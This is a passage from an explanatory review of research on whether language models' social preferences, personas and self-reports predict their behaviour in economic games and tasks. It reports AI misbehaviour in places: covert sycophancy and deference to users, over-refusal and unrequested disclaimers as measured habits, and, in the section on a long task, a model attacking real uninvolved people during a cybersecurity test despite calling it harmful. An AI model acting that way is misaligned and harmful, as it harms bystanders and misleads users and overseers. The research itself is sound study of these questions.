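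The last round of a game of known length is especially useful because the partner has no later round in which to reward cooperation. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, which randomised the option labels, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than 54 per cent of games in each of the first nine rounds but in none in the tenth. Its earlier cooperation looks like a strategy for earning points. Claude Opus 4.6 almost always cooperated in the first round and did so 56.9 per cent of the time in the last, compared with 10 to 20 per cent for people. This is better evidence of a cooperative disposition, although the paper acknowledges that such models may not be inclined to reason backwards from the end of the game. Some of Claude's decline may also be retaliation, since the opponents included programs that always defected.

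## Whether measured social preferences carry over to other games

A model that gives weight to other players' payoffs should do so in more than one game, and also in simple choices about how to divide money. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) tested this on three open models: Google's Gemma 4 31B, Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B. Each model completed 15 preference measures, ten from research on people and five that the researchers designed. It also played three social dilemmas with a scripted partner. The models did all of this without a persona and as 24 characters.

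The preference measures poorly predicted how the models played without a persona. When the models were assigned personas, their play in one game predicted their play in another fairly well. This is some of the best evidence so far for stable tendencies in models' behaviour, but because the personas were assigned, it mainly concerns how consistently models carry out instructions.

### Choices instead of self-descriptions

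In these measures, respondents choose between outcomes instead of describing themselves as they would in a personality questionnaire. Several of the measures assess social value orientation, the weight a person gives to someone else's payoff relative to their own. In the version from *Measuring Social Value Orientation* (Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf, 2011), the respondent makes six choices about how many points she and another person get. In one, she gets 85 points regardless and chooses how many the other person gets, from 15 to 85. In another, she gives up one point for every point she gives the other person.

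If *s* is the average number of points she keeps and *o* the average number she gives, her score is the angle

SVO = arctan((*o* − 50)/(*s* − 50))

Someone who gives 70 and keeps 80 has an angle of about 34 degrees, the angle whose tangent is 20/30. Murphy and colleagues class angles above 57.15 degrees as altruistic, those from 22.45 to 57.15 as prosocial, those from −12.04 to 22.45 as individualistic, and those below −12.04 as competitive.

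In people, the score is stable. Among 46 people who took the test twice, a week apart, the two scores correlated at 0.92. Frei, Wehrli and colleagues (2025) followed a larger group in *Test–retest reliability of the SVO-Slider Measure and other psychometric measures* and found correlations of 0.64 after two years and 0.58 after four. Choices in the dictator game and the prisoner's dilemma were less stable. But the score correlated only 0.24 with cooperation when Murphy and colleagues had 100 people take the test and then play a prisoner's dilemma once.

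### Separating preferences from mistakes

To compare the measures with the games, Abels and colleagues put both on one scale. They assume that a player values an outcome by the formula

*U* = *m*[(1 − *a*)*X* + *aY*] − *q*|*X* − *Y*| + *vE*

Here *X* is the player's own payoff, *Y* is the partner's payoff and *E* is the effect on the environment, which never adds to anyone's payoff. The weights *m*, *q* and *v* show how much money, equality and the environment matter to the player, and their absolute values add up to 1. A negative *q* means the player likes inequality. Altruism, *a*, is the partner's share of the weight on money. When *a* is 0, the player values only its own payoff, and when *a* is 0.5, it weights both payoffs equally.

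Players don't always choose what they value most, so the researchers estimated five more quantities, which describe how a player gets from values to a choice:

- **Discounting:** how much less later rounds count than the current one.
- **Short planning:** how often the player considers only the current round.
- **Precision:** how reliably it picks the option it values more.
- **Repetition:** how strongly it leans towards its previous choice.
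- **Lapses:** how often it picks at random.

In one of the games, the collective-risk dilemma, each of two players receives 10 tokens a round and decides how many to contribute. If their contributions total less than a threshold, both players may lose some or all of the tokens they kept.

Suppose that the threshold is 10, that a shortfall brings a 70 per cent chance of losing everything kept in that round, and that there are two rounds. The partner contributes 5 in the first round. In the second, it contributes 10 minus whatever the player contributed in the first. Three kinds of player would open as follows:

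| Player | First contribution | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish, considers only this round | 5 | Keeps 5 tokens for certain; contributing nothing would leave 3 on average |
| Selfish, plans ahead | 0 | The partner then pays the full 10 in the second round, so the player earns 13 on average instead of 10 |
| Values both payoffs equally | 5 | The pair keeps 20 tokens over the two rounds instead of 14.5 on average |

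A contribution of 5 could therefore come from concern for the partner or from poor planning. A single round of the public goods game, for example, can separate these explanations. Contributing always costs the contributor money in that game, so a selfish player would give nothing even if it planned badly.

Precision works through the gap in value between two options. Measured in units of ten tokens, the short-sighted selfish player values contributing 5 at 0.5 and contributing nothing at 0.3. With a precision of β, it picks the better of the two exp(β × 0.2) times as often as the other, or about seven times as often if β is 10. Repetition raises the chance of the previous choice. The probability of each of the 11 possible contributions is then

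*P* = (1 − ε)[(1 − ω)*P*(full planning) + ω*P*(short planning)] + ε/11

where ω is the rate of short planning and ε the rate of lapses.

Abels and colleagues wrote 500 scenarios for each game, varying the number of rounds from one to five, along with the payoffs, starting inequalities and partner rules. The third game was a common-pool resource dilemma, in which both players draw on a shared stock that regrows but can collapse. They estimated each model's preferences and decision habits together from its choices across the scenarios. They acknowledge that this does not fully separate the two, because different combinations can explain the same choices.

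### How the models played without a character

Without a persona, all three models gave a token for the other person about as much weight as one for themselves on the preference measures, but their estimated altruism was close to zero in every game. The weight on the environment was also high on the measures and much lower in the games. Inequality had little weight in either.

Abels and colleagues then used the preferences estimated from the measures to predict play in the last round of each game. In all nine combinations of model and game, the model earned more for itself than predicted. The gap was especially large for Muse and Qwen in the public goods game, where they left their partner with little although the predicted split was more even. Poor planning over several rounds cannot explain these errors, because in the last round there is nothing left to plan for.

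The social-approval account can explain why a model that is generous when dividing money might not be generous in other games. The generous option is easy to recognise there, but in a game with rounds, thresholds and a partner's rule to work out, the model may treat the task as a problem with a best answer.

Differences between the tasks could also explain part of the gap. The game prompts disclosed the partner's rule, such as copying the model's last move, so a model might reasonably have treated the partner as a program with no interests of its own. Environmental choices in the preference measures sent tokens to a non-profit organisation or retired emission permits, whereas the environment in the games was an abstract number of units. A model could consistently give more weight to the donations and permits than to the abstract units.

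All three models showed near-zero altruism in all three games. This is the study's most direct evidence about how models play without a persona, but it doesn't distinguish one model from another. The weight they gave the environment was less consistent across games. All three gave it more weight in the collective-risk dilemma than in the common-pool game, where it was close to zero.

### How well the models followed their characters

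The 24 characters combined different priorities, such as caring only about one's own payoff, or about other people's payoffs and the environment. Some preferred more inequality. One had no priorities, which left 23 with target weights. The prompts described the priorities in words, without numbers.

The table shows how closely the estimated weights matched the targets. It also shows the weight the models gave the environment when it was the character's only priority, for which the target was 1.

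| Setting | Correlation with targets | Weight on the environment (target 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Collective-risk dilemma | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Public goods game | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Common-pool resource dilemma | 0.87 | 0.42 |
| Preference measures | 0.83 | 0.95 |

These correlations are high partly because many of the targets were extreme. In the games, characters with target altruism of 0 and 1 had average estimates of 0.05 and 0.93. Intermediate targets were much harder to tell apart. Target weights on money of one-third and one-half produced almost the same estimates, 0.47 and 0.48. This may be due to vague instructions rather than a failure of the models, since a phrase such as "care deeply" does not specify whether a priority should count for a third or a half.

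The low figure of 0.42 may be due as much to the common-pool game as to the models. Holding back in that game can protect both the stock and the player's own earnings, so a model's choices are weaker evidence of which one it values.

### Predicting one game from another

In the transfer test, Abels and colleagues estimated preferences and decision habits for a model and character in one game, then used these estimates unchanged to predict the same character's choices in another. They compared these predictions with those of a nearly perfect planner that followed the character's target weights exactly.

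In 15 of the 18 comparisons (three models and six ordered pairs of games), the transferred estimates predicted the model's exact choice more often than the perfect planner did. In all 18, they gave better probabilities for the full range of possible choices. Play in the collective-risk dilemma was the best guide to each of the other two games, for all three models and on all six measures of accuracy. The researchers suggest that the dilemma resembles the public goods game because contributing has an immediate cost, and the common-pool game because contributing, like restraint in that game, can prevent a collective loss.

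The perfect planner is a weak baseline because it gives almost no probability to any choice but the best one, and so predicts badly whenever a model errs. The transferred estimates include the model's error rate, so some of their advantage may come from accounting for mistakes rather than from capturing the model's preferences.

The estimated weights allow a second comparison, which includes the preference measures. Across characters, weights from one game generally correlated with weights from another about as strongly as the targets did. The preference measures correlated less strongly with the games' weights, mainly for money and the environment. For altruism, the preference closest to cooperation, they correlated about as strongly as another game's weights did in Gemma and Qwen. The measures therefore failed to predict generosity mostly in models that had no persona.

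As in other persona experiments, the model received its instruction every time it played, which is enough to make its play similar from one game to the next. The reported transfer scores are averages over the 23 characters with targets and exclude the models without a persona. They show that instructed priorities carry over between games, which is useful to anyone who wants a model to act on their behalf, but they don't show that a model has lasting priorities of its own.

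The results for inequality may be slightly better evidence of a disposition. Weights from one game were usually closer to those from another game than to the targets, so some of the models' departures from the targets recurred across games. A lasting bias in the model could produce this pattern, but so could the wording of the character descriptions. Each character had only one description, and if it suggested a different balance from the one the researchers intended, every game would show the same departure. Rewording the descriptions would help to separate these explanations. A departure that persisted after rewording and differed between models would be much better evidence of a disposition.

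### Giving models a person's orientation

In a second study from October 2026, *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, Saponara, Abels and colleagues gave eight models the social value orientation of real people and had them play a centipede game. Two players take turns either taking 75 per cent of a pot, which ends the game and leaves the rest to the partner, or passing. The pot starts at 40 points and grows by 40 with each pass. Taking at the first turn earns 30 points. Passing earns only 20 if the partner then takes, but can earn more if the game goes on. If nobody takes in six turns, both players get nothing in one version and split the pot equally in the other.

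Each prompt listed one person's six allocation choices, their angle and a label such as "prosocial", and told the model to act accordingly. The researchers used 56 such profiles and weighted them by how common they were among the participants. The profiles brought the models' chances of taking closer to people's, reducing the average error by 36 per cent in the version with an equal split and by 25 per cent in the version that ends with nothing. But in the latter, a player who tossed a coin at every turn would still have resembled people more than six of the eight models did.

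More prosocial profiles generally made the models pass more often. The exception was the last turn of the version where a final pass leaves both players with no points. There, more prosocial profiles made the models slightly more likely to take, which is the kinder move. A model that merely associated "prosocial" with passing would have passed more often instead. The options were also labelled X and Y, whereas the profile and the moves shared wording in the prisoner's dilemma study by Sakai and colleagues. This result is therefore better evidence than theirs that models apply a profile to the payoffs.

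When the models took the orientation test without a profile, their scores changed with the order of the options, which shouldn't happen if the scores reflect a stable preference. The scores also tended to be higher when a prompt asked the model to predict a participant's choice instead of making its own, and GPT-5.4 moved from self-interested to prosocial. This second change is weaker evidence against a stable preference, because a person may also expect others to choose differently.

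Saponara and colleagues found no relation between these scores and how the models played without a profile, but with only eight models, they could easily have missed a moderate one.

The models' play without a profile was steadier than their scores. It varied more from model to model than between the two versions of the game or the two kinds of prompt. GPT-5.1 passed at every turn in the version with an equal split, while GPT-5.4, released less than six months later, chose to take from the third turn onward. This steadiness could reflect a disposition, but it could also mean that the models ignored how the game ended, although the ending affected people's choices. Three of the eight models scored below 23 per cent on a comprehension test of the rules.

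An earlier experiment suggests that an assigned orientation may not fully replace a model's own tendencies. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025) gave players different orientation angles in Port of Mars, a game where players weigh their own points against the upkeep of a shared system. The group survived in 81 per cent of games, significantly more often than groups of people do. The paper suggests that the models may have a built-in prosocial tendency that the prompt cannot fully override, or that they may have communicated more consistently than people, which also helps human groups survive. Abels and colleagues found near-zero altruism in games without a persona, which gives some reason to prefer the second explanation, although the games and models were different.

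### Tendencies without instructions

A direct test of whether unprompted tendencies carry over would rank many models in one game and check whether the ranking holds in another. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* comes closest to this. It covered 25 models and 38 games, without personas, and found that trust followed a pattern similar to cooperation. GPT-5 Nano almost never cooperated and had the lowest trust score (0.03), while Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated about 70 per cent of the time and had the highest (0.66). These results are better evidence than the persona experiments that a tendency can extend from one kind of game to another, although most of the strongest models played each scripted opponent only once per game.

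The paper also concludes that cooperative models bargain as hard as others, because demands ranged from 32 to 51 per cent of the sum regardless of how much a model cooperated. That conclusion is doubtful, since the figures come from games between models, and the models that cooperated about 70 per cent of the time did not play in those games. Elsewhere the paper reports that Anthropic's models, which include the most cooperative ones, demanded less than OpenAI's newest models.

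Models also show regular preferences outside games. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models from ten developers choose between two tasks and then start the one they picked. The choice decided what the model did next, unlike a bet with imaginary money. Economists call preferences inferred from such choices revealed preferences.

The models preferred explaining a concept to giving relationship advice, and technical work to real estate. They were more inclined to choose the shorter version of a task when the task was tedious than when it was creative. They also avoided questions whose honest answer the user would not want to hear. The fitted ratings imply that a model would pick such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy. It resembles the agreeable manner that models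 report on questionnaires, but it appears in their choices.

The models largely shared these preferences. For a typical pair of models, the rankings of question types correlated at about 0.79, and the rankings of occupational tasks at 0.5 to 0.6. Like agreeableness scores, the preferences are therefore of little use for predicting which models will cooperate more. The study included no base models, so it cannot show whether fine-tuning produced the shared preferences.

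The order of the options also affected the choices. When choosing between questions, six of the 20 models favoured the first or second position so strongly that they would have picked it at least 76 per cent of the time if they had liked both questions equally. The researchers corrected the ratings for this bias. More capable models were more consistent, making fewer circular choices such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Results from small models may therefore understate how coherent the strongest models' preferences are, at least over tasks. None of the tasks required a model to rely on a partner or give anything up for one, so the results do not show whether its trust or generosity is equally coherent.

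## Self-report and behaviour in the same conversation and in separate ones

A personality questionnaire may fail to predict a model's choices because the questions are too general, or because the model's earlier answers are not in the conversation when it makes the choices. Kocielnik and colleagues tested both explanations on 11 models. They compared the Big Five with questions about one specific act, and gave each questionnaire either in the same conversation as a behavioural task or in a separate one. Within a conversation, the specific questions predicted behaviour fairly well on three of four tasks. In separate conversations, only two models still showed a positive link between self-report and behaviour overall.

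### Questions about one act

The specific questions follow the theory of planned behaviour, which the psychologist Icek Ajzen developed to predict what people do from what they think about doing it. According to the theory, a person's intention depends on whether she thinks the act is a good idea (attitude), whether she feels social pressure to do it (subjective norm) and whether she thinks she can do it (perceived control). If she really can do it, the intention leads to the act.

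In *Constructing a Theory of Planned Behavior Questionnaire*, Ajzen tells researchers to define the behaviour by its target, action, context and time before writing any questions. In his example, patients who have just had surgery rate how likely they are to exercise for at least 20 minutes, three times a week, for the next three months. Three months later, the researchers ask them whether they did.

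The table contrasts a Big Five item with an intention item from the experiment. The last row illustrates how a researcher could write such an item for the trust game and doesn't come from any study.

| Questionnaire | Item |
|---|---|
| Big Five (agreeableness) | I see myself as someone who "is helpful and unselfish with others" |
| Planned behaviour (sycophancy) | "I intend to follow independent judgement consistently when answering moral dilemmas" |
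| Planned behaviour (trust game, illustration only) | I intend to send at least $5 of my $10 to an unknown partner in the one-round game that follows |

The trust-game item specifies the partner, the amount, the game and the time. Because the item is so specific, agreement would show nothing about whether the model trusts a colleague's advice. A model could also agree out of generosity, without expecting any money back.

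Armitage and Conner (2001), in *Efficacy of the Theory of Planned Behaviour*, combined 185 studies of people and found that the theory explained 27 per cent of the variation in behaviour. Kocielnik and colleagues use the review's average correlation between intention and behaviour, about 0.47, as their human benchmark. Correlations between broad traits and behaviour rarely exceed 0.20.

The human figures are partly inflated, however, because many of the studies relied on people's own reports of their behaviour. The theory explained 31 per cent of the variation in self-reported behaviour but only 21 per cent when researchers observed the behaviour or had objective records. In one study that Armitage and Conner describe, people's attitudes to tax evasion correlated with what they said about their own taxes but not with official documents.

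### The experiment

The four tasks resemble those in the group's earlier study, *The Personality Illusion*: the card game (risk-taking), the moral dilemmas with a user who disagrees (sycophancy), the repeated confidence ratings (honesty) and the word-sorting task (implicit bias).

Each set of specific questions was about one of two strategies. For sycophancy, the strategies were using independent judgement and deferring to the user when uncertain. For risk-taking, they were avoiding losses and seeking gains. Each model answered about both strategies under 27 combinations of temperature, random seed and system prompt, giving 54 observations per task.

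The researchers then scored how well the model's behaviour matched the strategy it had been asked about. Roughly, a model that switched its answer in 20 per cent of the dilemmas would score 0.8 for independent judgement and 0.2 for deference. This scoring method affects several of the results.

No prompt told the models to act consistently with their answers. But the card-game questions referred to the next 20 rounds, so the models could easily tell that a task would follow.

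### In one conversation

When the questionnaire and task were in the same conversation, answers to the specific questions correlated with behaviour at 0.67 for honesty, 0.47 for sycophancy and 0.22 for risk-taking. The average for these three tasks was 0.40, close to the human benchmark. The correlation for implicit bias was −0.59, and including it lowers the average to 0.25.

Models differed greatly, even when they came from the same company. Across all four tasks, the average correlation was 0.75 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

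Big Five scores did not predict behaviour under the same conditions. The researchers chose two relevant traits for each task, such as agreeableness for sycophancy. On the three tasks where the specific questions did predict behaviour, the better of the two traits correlated with it at no more than 0.07. Of 88 correlations for individual models, three were statistically significant, compared with about four expected by chance.

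This is weaker evidence against the Big Five than it seems, because each model's scores varied little from run to run, and that variation was mostly noise. For agreeableness, scores from matched runs in shared and separate conversations correlated only 0.07. Even if agreeableness truly correlated 0.20 with a perfectly reliable measure of behaviour, noise at this level would reduce the expected correlation to about 0.05. The analysis was therefore very unlikely to detect a link as strong as those found in people.

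Comparing models with one another avoids this problem, but 11 models are too few for precise estimates. Models that reported more neuroticism took fewer risks with the cards, as more neurotic people do. The estimate for agreeableness and sycophancy was too uncertain to show a relation in either direction.

The researchers acknowledge that the specific questions also had an advantage by design, because they named the strategy that the behaviour would be scored against and the Big Five questions did not. On three of the four tasks, a model's runs fell into two clusters, one for each strategy, so the correlation mostly reflects the gap between the clusters. For example, models gave in to the user in almost none of the dilemmas after questions about independent judgement, compared with 43 per cent after questions about deference. A model that also endorsed independence more strongly than deference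 would show a positive correlation, even if stronger endorsement of independence did not go with less deference within the independence cluster.

To check for this, the researchers paired runs that differed only in the strategy and correlated the differences in answers with the differences in raw behaviour. The correlation for sycophancy disappeared (−0.02), while the one for risk-taking rose from 0.22 to 0.46. Risk-taking was also the only task where answers and behaviour rose and fell together within each cluster. The risk-taking correlation, though initially the smallest of the three, may therefore be the best evidence that a model's stated intention reflects how it will act.

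### In separate conversations

The links between self-report and behaviour within one conversation could come from a common cause in training, or from the model's earlier answers priming its later behaviour. Moving the task to a fresh conversation removes only the priming.

Using separate conversations is a harder test than people face, because people remember filling in a questionnaire and the memory can change what they do. Asking people whether they intend to buy a car, for instance, makes them more likely to buy one.

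The last column of the table shows how closely behaviour after the questionnaire matched behaviour in a fresh conversation with the same settings.

| Task | Link in one conversation | Link in separate conversations | Stability of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

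If models behave the same way without the questionnaire, the questionnaire can't have caused the behaviour, and any link between self-report and behaviour must have another source. This was the case for implicit bias. If their behaviour changes, priming is the likelier explanation for the link, as it was for sycophancy. The models' answers about sycophancy were moderately stable, with a correlation of 0.59 between the two settings, so the link disappeared mainly because their behaviour changed.

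The average behaviour shows the priming more directly:

| Questionnaire before the task | Dilemmas in which the model gave in | Cards turned over |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 8.9 |
| About independence, or avoiding losses | 0% | 8.1 |
| About deference, or seeking gains | 43% | 18.9 |
| Big Five | 17% | 13.2 |

Models gave in less often after questions about deference than after no questions. The Big Five items also changed behaviour on both tasks, although they don't mention deference or card games. Acting in line with a stated intention can't explain those changes. The researchers suggest that answering questions about oneself brings traits and values into the conversation, which affect what follows. A long questionnaire could also make it more obvious that the model is being assessed, as in the experiments by Salecha and colleagues.

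The stability figure of −0.02 for sycophancy is an average over very different models, including Qwen3 235B at −0.96 and Gemini 2.5 Flash at −0.90, so it does not show that models gave in at random. Correlations this negative are unlikely to be noise and probably result from the scoring. Suppose a model gives in to the user 0 per cent of the time after questions about independence, 45 per cent after questions about deference, and 90 per cent in a fresh conversation. It scores 1.00 for independence and 0.45 for deference in the shared conversations, but 0.10 and 0.90 in the fresh one. The order reverses, so the correlation is strongly negative.

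Such a model may have a steady tendency to give in that appears whenever no questionnaire comes first. The experiment is good evidence that a questionnaire can suppress sycophancy, but weaker evidence that models have no disposition towards it. The average link of −0.07 could hide similar differences, because a model that favours independence would show a positive link if it rarely gives in and a negative one if it usually does.

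Honesty is the clearest case of a positive link between self-report and behaviour that remained in separate conversations, but three models account for most of it. The correlation there was 0.97 for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.95 for Qwen3 235B and 0.86 for Claude Haiku 4.5, and no higher than 0.15 for seven of the others. The two honesty strategies, reporting well-calibrated confidence and keeping confidence stable, were also not opposites, so a model could do both. The researchers therefore call their evidence of a common cause provisional.

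Across all four tasks, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive link between self-report and behaviour in separate conversations. Claude's link fell from 0.75 in the same conversation to 0.65 in separate ones, while Llama's rose from 0.38 to 0.66. The count of two slightly understates the other models' results, because the overall figures include the negative links for implicit bias. For example, Qwen3 235B's overall link fell from 0.72 to −0.14, even though its correlation for honesty was very high.

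### Adding characters

Kocielnik and colleagues also tested whether giving a model a fixed identity would restore the link between its self-reports and its behaviour. Each model played 30 characters, including a makeup artist, a youth pastor who enjoys video games and a bus driver who dislikes gossipy politicians. Both conversations included the character's description.

The characters made self-reports more consistent between shared and separate conversations. The correlation between the two rose from 0.53 to 0.67 for stated intentions and from 0.01 to 0.61 for openness. But none of the nine models that had lacked a positive link between self-report and behaviour in separate conversations gained one. The average link rose only from −0.07 to 0.09 for sycophancy, and it fell from 0.53 to 0.38 for honesty. The two models that had kept a link without characters still had one, but it was weaker.

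The persona descriptions may have been a poor choice for this purpose because most give a job or a hobby, which gives a model little reason to defer more or less to a user. A persona can change both answers and behaviour when its description is relevant to that behaviour, as with the more and less agreeable characters that Shah and colleagues wrote.

### The negative link for implicit bias

In the implicit-bias task, models that reported a stronger intention to avoid bias seemed to show more of it. This negative link between self-report and behaviour was strongest in the two Claude models, at −0.97 and −0.95, and nearly absent in Qwen3 235B and Llama 4 Maverick. Kocielnik and colleagues compare the pattern with compensatory effort in people, who may express a bias more strongly when they try hard to suppress it. They suggest that safety training taught models to state unbiased intentions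 without removing the associations they had learned from text.

But the scoring can produce a strong negative correlation even if intentions have no effect on bias. The two strategies were to categorise without bias and to categorise quickly and intuitively. The researchers counted stereotyped answers as a match for the second. Suppose a model's bias is always 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, whatever questions come first, and it rates its intention to be unbiased at 6.5 out of 7 and its intention to be intuitive at 4.

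| Strategy in the questionnaire | Stated intention | Actual bias | Match with strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 6.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Intuitive | 4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The correlation is negative because the higher intention goes with the lower match. Yet the model was equally biased both times, and trying to be unbiased did not increase its bias. The near-perfect stability of 0.98 fits this explanation, because it suggests the questionnaires hardly affected the models' bias.

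The researchers' own checks also give little support to their interpretation. When they compared paired runs using raw bias scores, the strong negative link disappeared and the correlation was 0.16. They then suggest that the effect comes from differences between models, and that models that state stronger intentions are more biased overall. But the slope between models was only −0.03. The scoring would push that slope towards zero anyway, because a model's scores for two opposite strategies average about one-half no matter how biased the model is.

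A simpler conclusion is that models approved of unbiased categorisation but still gave stereotyped answers. The social-approval account predicts this, and a developer who relied on the questionnaire would miss the bias. However, the word task may exaggerate the gap, because the model had to assign every word to one of two groups, with no neutral option.

### Trust and cooperation

None of the four tasks involved relying on a partner or sharing money, so the experiment gives no direct estimate for trust or cooperation. Earlier results suggest that both would resemble sycophancy and risk-taking more than implicit bias. Dong and colleagues found that the amount a model sends in a trust game changes with the story, and Sakai and colleagues found that models cooperated more after reading a description of their own personality. If behaviour is this easy to influence, giving a model a trust questionnaire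 just before a trust game may create much of the agreement between its answers and its behaviour.

A researcher could measure this effect by having a model play the game in separate conversations with no questionnaire, after a trust questionnaire, and after an unrelated one. Suppose the model sends $5 with no questionnaire and $8 after either questionnaire. Then answering questions raised the transfer by $3, and asking about trust had no additional effect. Comparing the trust score with the $5 sent without a questionnaire would be the fairer test of whether the score describes a disposition.

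The fresh conversation is also closer to ordinary use, because few users give a model a questionnaire before asking it to negotiate. Priming could still help to influence behaviour. In the sycophancy task, a few questions about independent judgement reduced the rate of giving in from 55 per cent to almost zero, a much larger effect than most attempts to predict behaviour have achieved.

### A harmful act during a long task

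A model's answers and actions can also differ when it works as an agent. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) examines a cybersecurity test during which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who were not involved. Researchers replayed the situation in a simulation and, from the same point in the task, either let the model continue or asked it directly about the people and the limits of the test.

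Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model often said an attack would harm real people but continued the attack when it resumed the task. Adding evidence that the people were real made it more likely to call the attack harmful but did not make it attack less. Six of the seven models tested showed some gap of this kind. The model had the same background information in both conditions, so missing information can't easily explain the difference.

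The gap depended partly on the question, and the researchers found clear evidence of it in just three models when they asked only whether the targeted person was real. The replays were also simulated, and some models may have acted on a suspicion that nobody could be hurt. A judgement that an act is harmful is also not a statement of intention, so the models might have answered differently if asked what they would do next. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but they could not test this without details of how the model was trained.

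## Whether better questionnaires predict behaviour

The Big Five describes how people differ, and language models may differ in other ways. Zierahn and colleagues note that psychologists developed and validated its questionnaires for people, and that it is unclear whether the questionnaires apply to models. If they don't, a model's agreeableness score may match its behaviour poorly only because researchers asked the wrong questions. Questions about one specific act predicted behaviour better than the Big Five did, at least within a single conversation.

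Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested whether a questionnaire about things language models actually do would predict their behaviour. The scores were very consistent but hardly predicted how people rated the models' replies.

### A questionnaire about model behaviour

Contreras wrote 300 items about habits known to vary between models, such as refusing harmless requests, adding unrequested disclaimers and agreeing with users' mistakes. For 240 items, a model rated a statement about itself, such as "I would rather over-refuse than under-refuse", from 1 to 5. For the other 60, it chose one of four replies to an imagined user. Twenty-five models from 17 developers, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered every item 30 times, each time in a new conversation.

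Contreras then looked for factors, groups of statements whose ratings rise and fall together across models, and found five, which used 100 of the 240 statements:

- **Responsiveness:** adapting to the user and engaging with the problem.
- **Deference:** keeping to the request and withholding judgement.
- **Guardedness:** caution, and refusal of ambiguous requests.
- **Boldness:** original and opinionated answers.
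- **Verbosity:** unrequested background, caveats and offers of more help.

Internal consistency was at least 0.93 for every factor, and scores from the first 15 runs correlated with scores from the last 15 at 0.965 or higher.

To measure behaviour, Contreras sent each model 20 ordinary messages, five times each, which produced 2,500 replies. One user planned to boil an expensive steak for an anniversary dinner, and another asked when the Roman Empire fell. A group of 151 people rated a sample of 300 replies on all five factors, and three language models rated all 2,500. To rate deference, for example, they scored how far they agreed that the AI had deferred to the user instead of offering its own judgement.

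The table shows how the models' self-reports correlated with these ratings. The two middle columns correct for unreliable ratings, as explained below.

| Factor | Correlation with people's ratings | Highest possible correlation | Corrected correlation | Correlation with model judges' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.68 | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.55 | −0.18 | 0.14 |
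| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.78 | −0.18 | −0.11 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.14 | −0.11 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.20 |

The correlation between models' descriptions of themselves and people's ratings of them averaged 0.09, with a margin of error from −0.07 to 0.18. Llama 4 Maverick, for instance, described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, but people rated it as much more guarded than average.

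Verbosity was the partial exception. Self-reports barely predicted how many words a model wrote (0.12) but were more closely related to how often it offered further help (0.35), so a model's verbosity score seems to reflect its unrequested extras more than the length of its replies.

Deference is the closest of the five factors to cooperativeness, but it's a poor measure of it. A model that says it uses collaborative words such as "let's" gets a lower deference score, and models that reported more deference tended to report less agreeableness on the Big Five (a correlation of −0.42, not significant after correction for multiple comparisons). Every model scored between 1.01 and 1.98 out of 5, which left little variation to predict. We would expect such low scores under the social-approval account, because the deference statements mostly describe a good assistant, and agreeing with any of them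 lowers the score.

The same scoring problem affects the other factors. About half of the original statements were reverse-keyed, but the final scoring key counts every statement within a factor in the same direction. For example, the responsiveness score falls if a model agrees that it treats instructions as a starting point, and also if it agrees that it follows instructions exactly. A model that agrees with both scores low, while one that rejects both scores high. This scoring cannot cancel out acquiescence, which may account for some of the high consistency, as Contreras acknowledges. The new questionnaire removes the borrowed human traits but still has this problem, which was one of the main faults of the old questionnaires.

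### Correcting for unreliable ratings

Noisy ratings could also make self-reports look worse at predicting behaviour than they are. A typical model's behaviour score was based on 37 human ratings, and people often disagreed about the same reply. Contreras estimated how reliable these scores were by repeatedly splitting each model's ratings into random halves and checking whether the two halves ranked the models similarly. Reliability was 0.31 for deference and verbosity and 0.62 for guardedness.

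Noise in either measure weakens the observed correlation. For verbosity, the reliabilities are 0.994 for the self-report and 0.31 for the ratings, so even if self-reports matched behaviour perfectly, the expected correlation with the ratings would be only √(0.994 × 0.31), or about 0.56. Dividing the observed 0.40 by 0.56 gives a corrected correlation of 0.71. The same calculation for guardedness gives −0.14/0.78, or −0.18. Noisy ratings may therefore explain most of the shortfall for verbosity, but they don't explain the failure to predict guardedness, since that correlation is still weak and negative after correction.

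The correction enlarges the margin of error along with the estimate. For deference, the margin widens from between −0.54 and 0.23 to between about −0.99 and 0.42, so the true correlation could still be anything from very strongly negative to moderately positive. For verbosity, the corrected margin runs from about −0.32 to above 1, which is impossible for a correlation, so the figure of 0.71 is rough. Contreras estimates that confirming a true correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models.

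Guardedness looks like the clearest failure because people's ratings were most reliable there, but most of the 20 messages gave a model no reason to be guarded. Cautious and bold models can both say when the Roman Empire fell, for example. On the four messages written to test guardedness, such as a request for a realistic scene about obtaining a fake driving licence, the correlation was 0.35, with a margin from −0.05 to 0.62. This suggests that a questionnaire may predict behaviour better in situations where the trait matters, but four messages are too few to rely on, and Contreras treats the result only as a hypothesis for further work.

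### Model judges

Developers often have language models rate other models' replies because human ratings are slow and expensive. In Contreras, the responsiveness scale had a correlation of 0.53 with model judges' ratings and 0.18 with people's ratings, so it would have seemed valid if Contreras had used only model judges.

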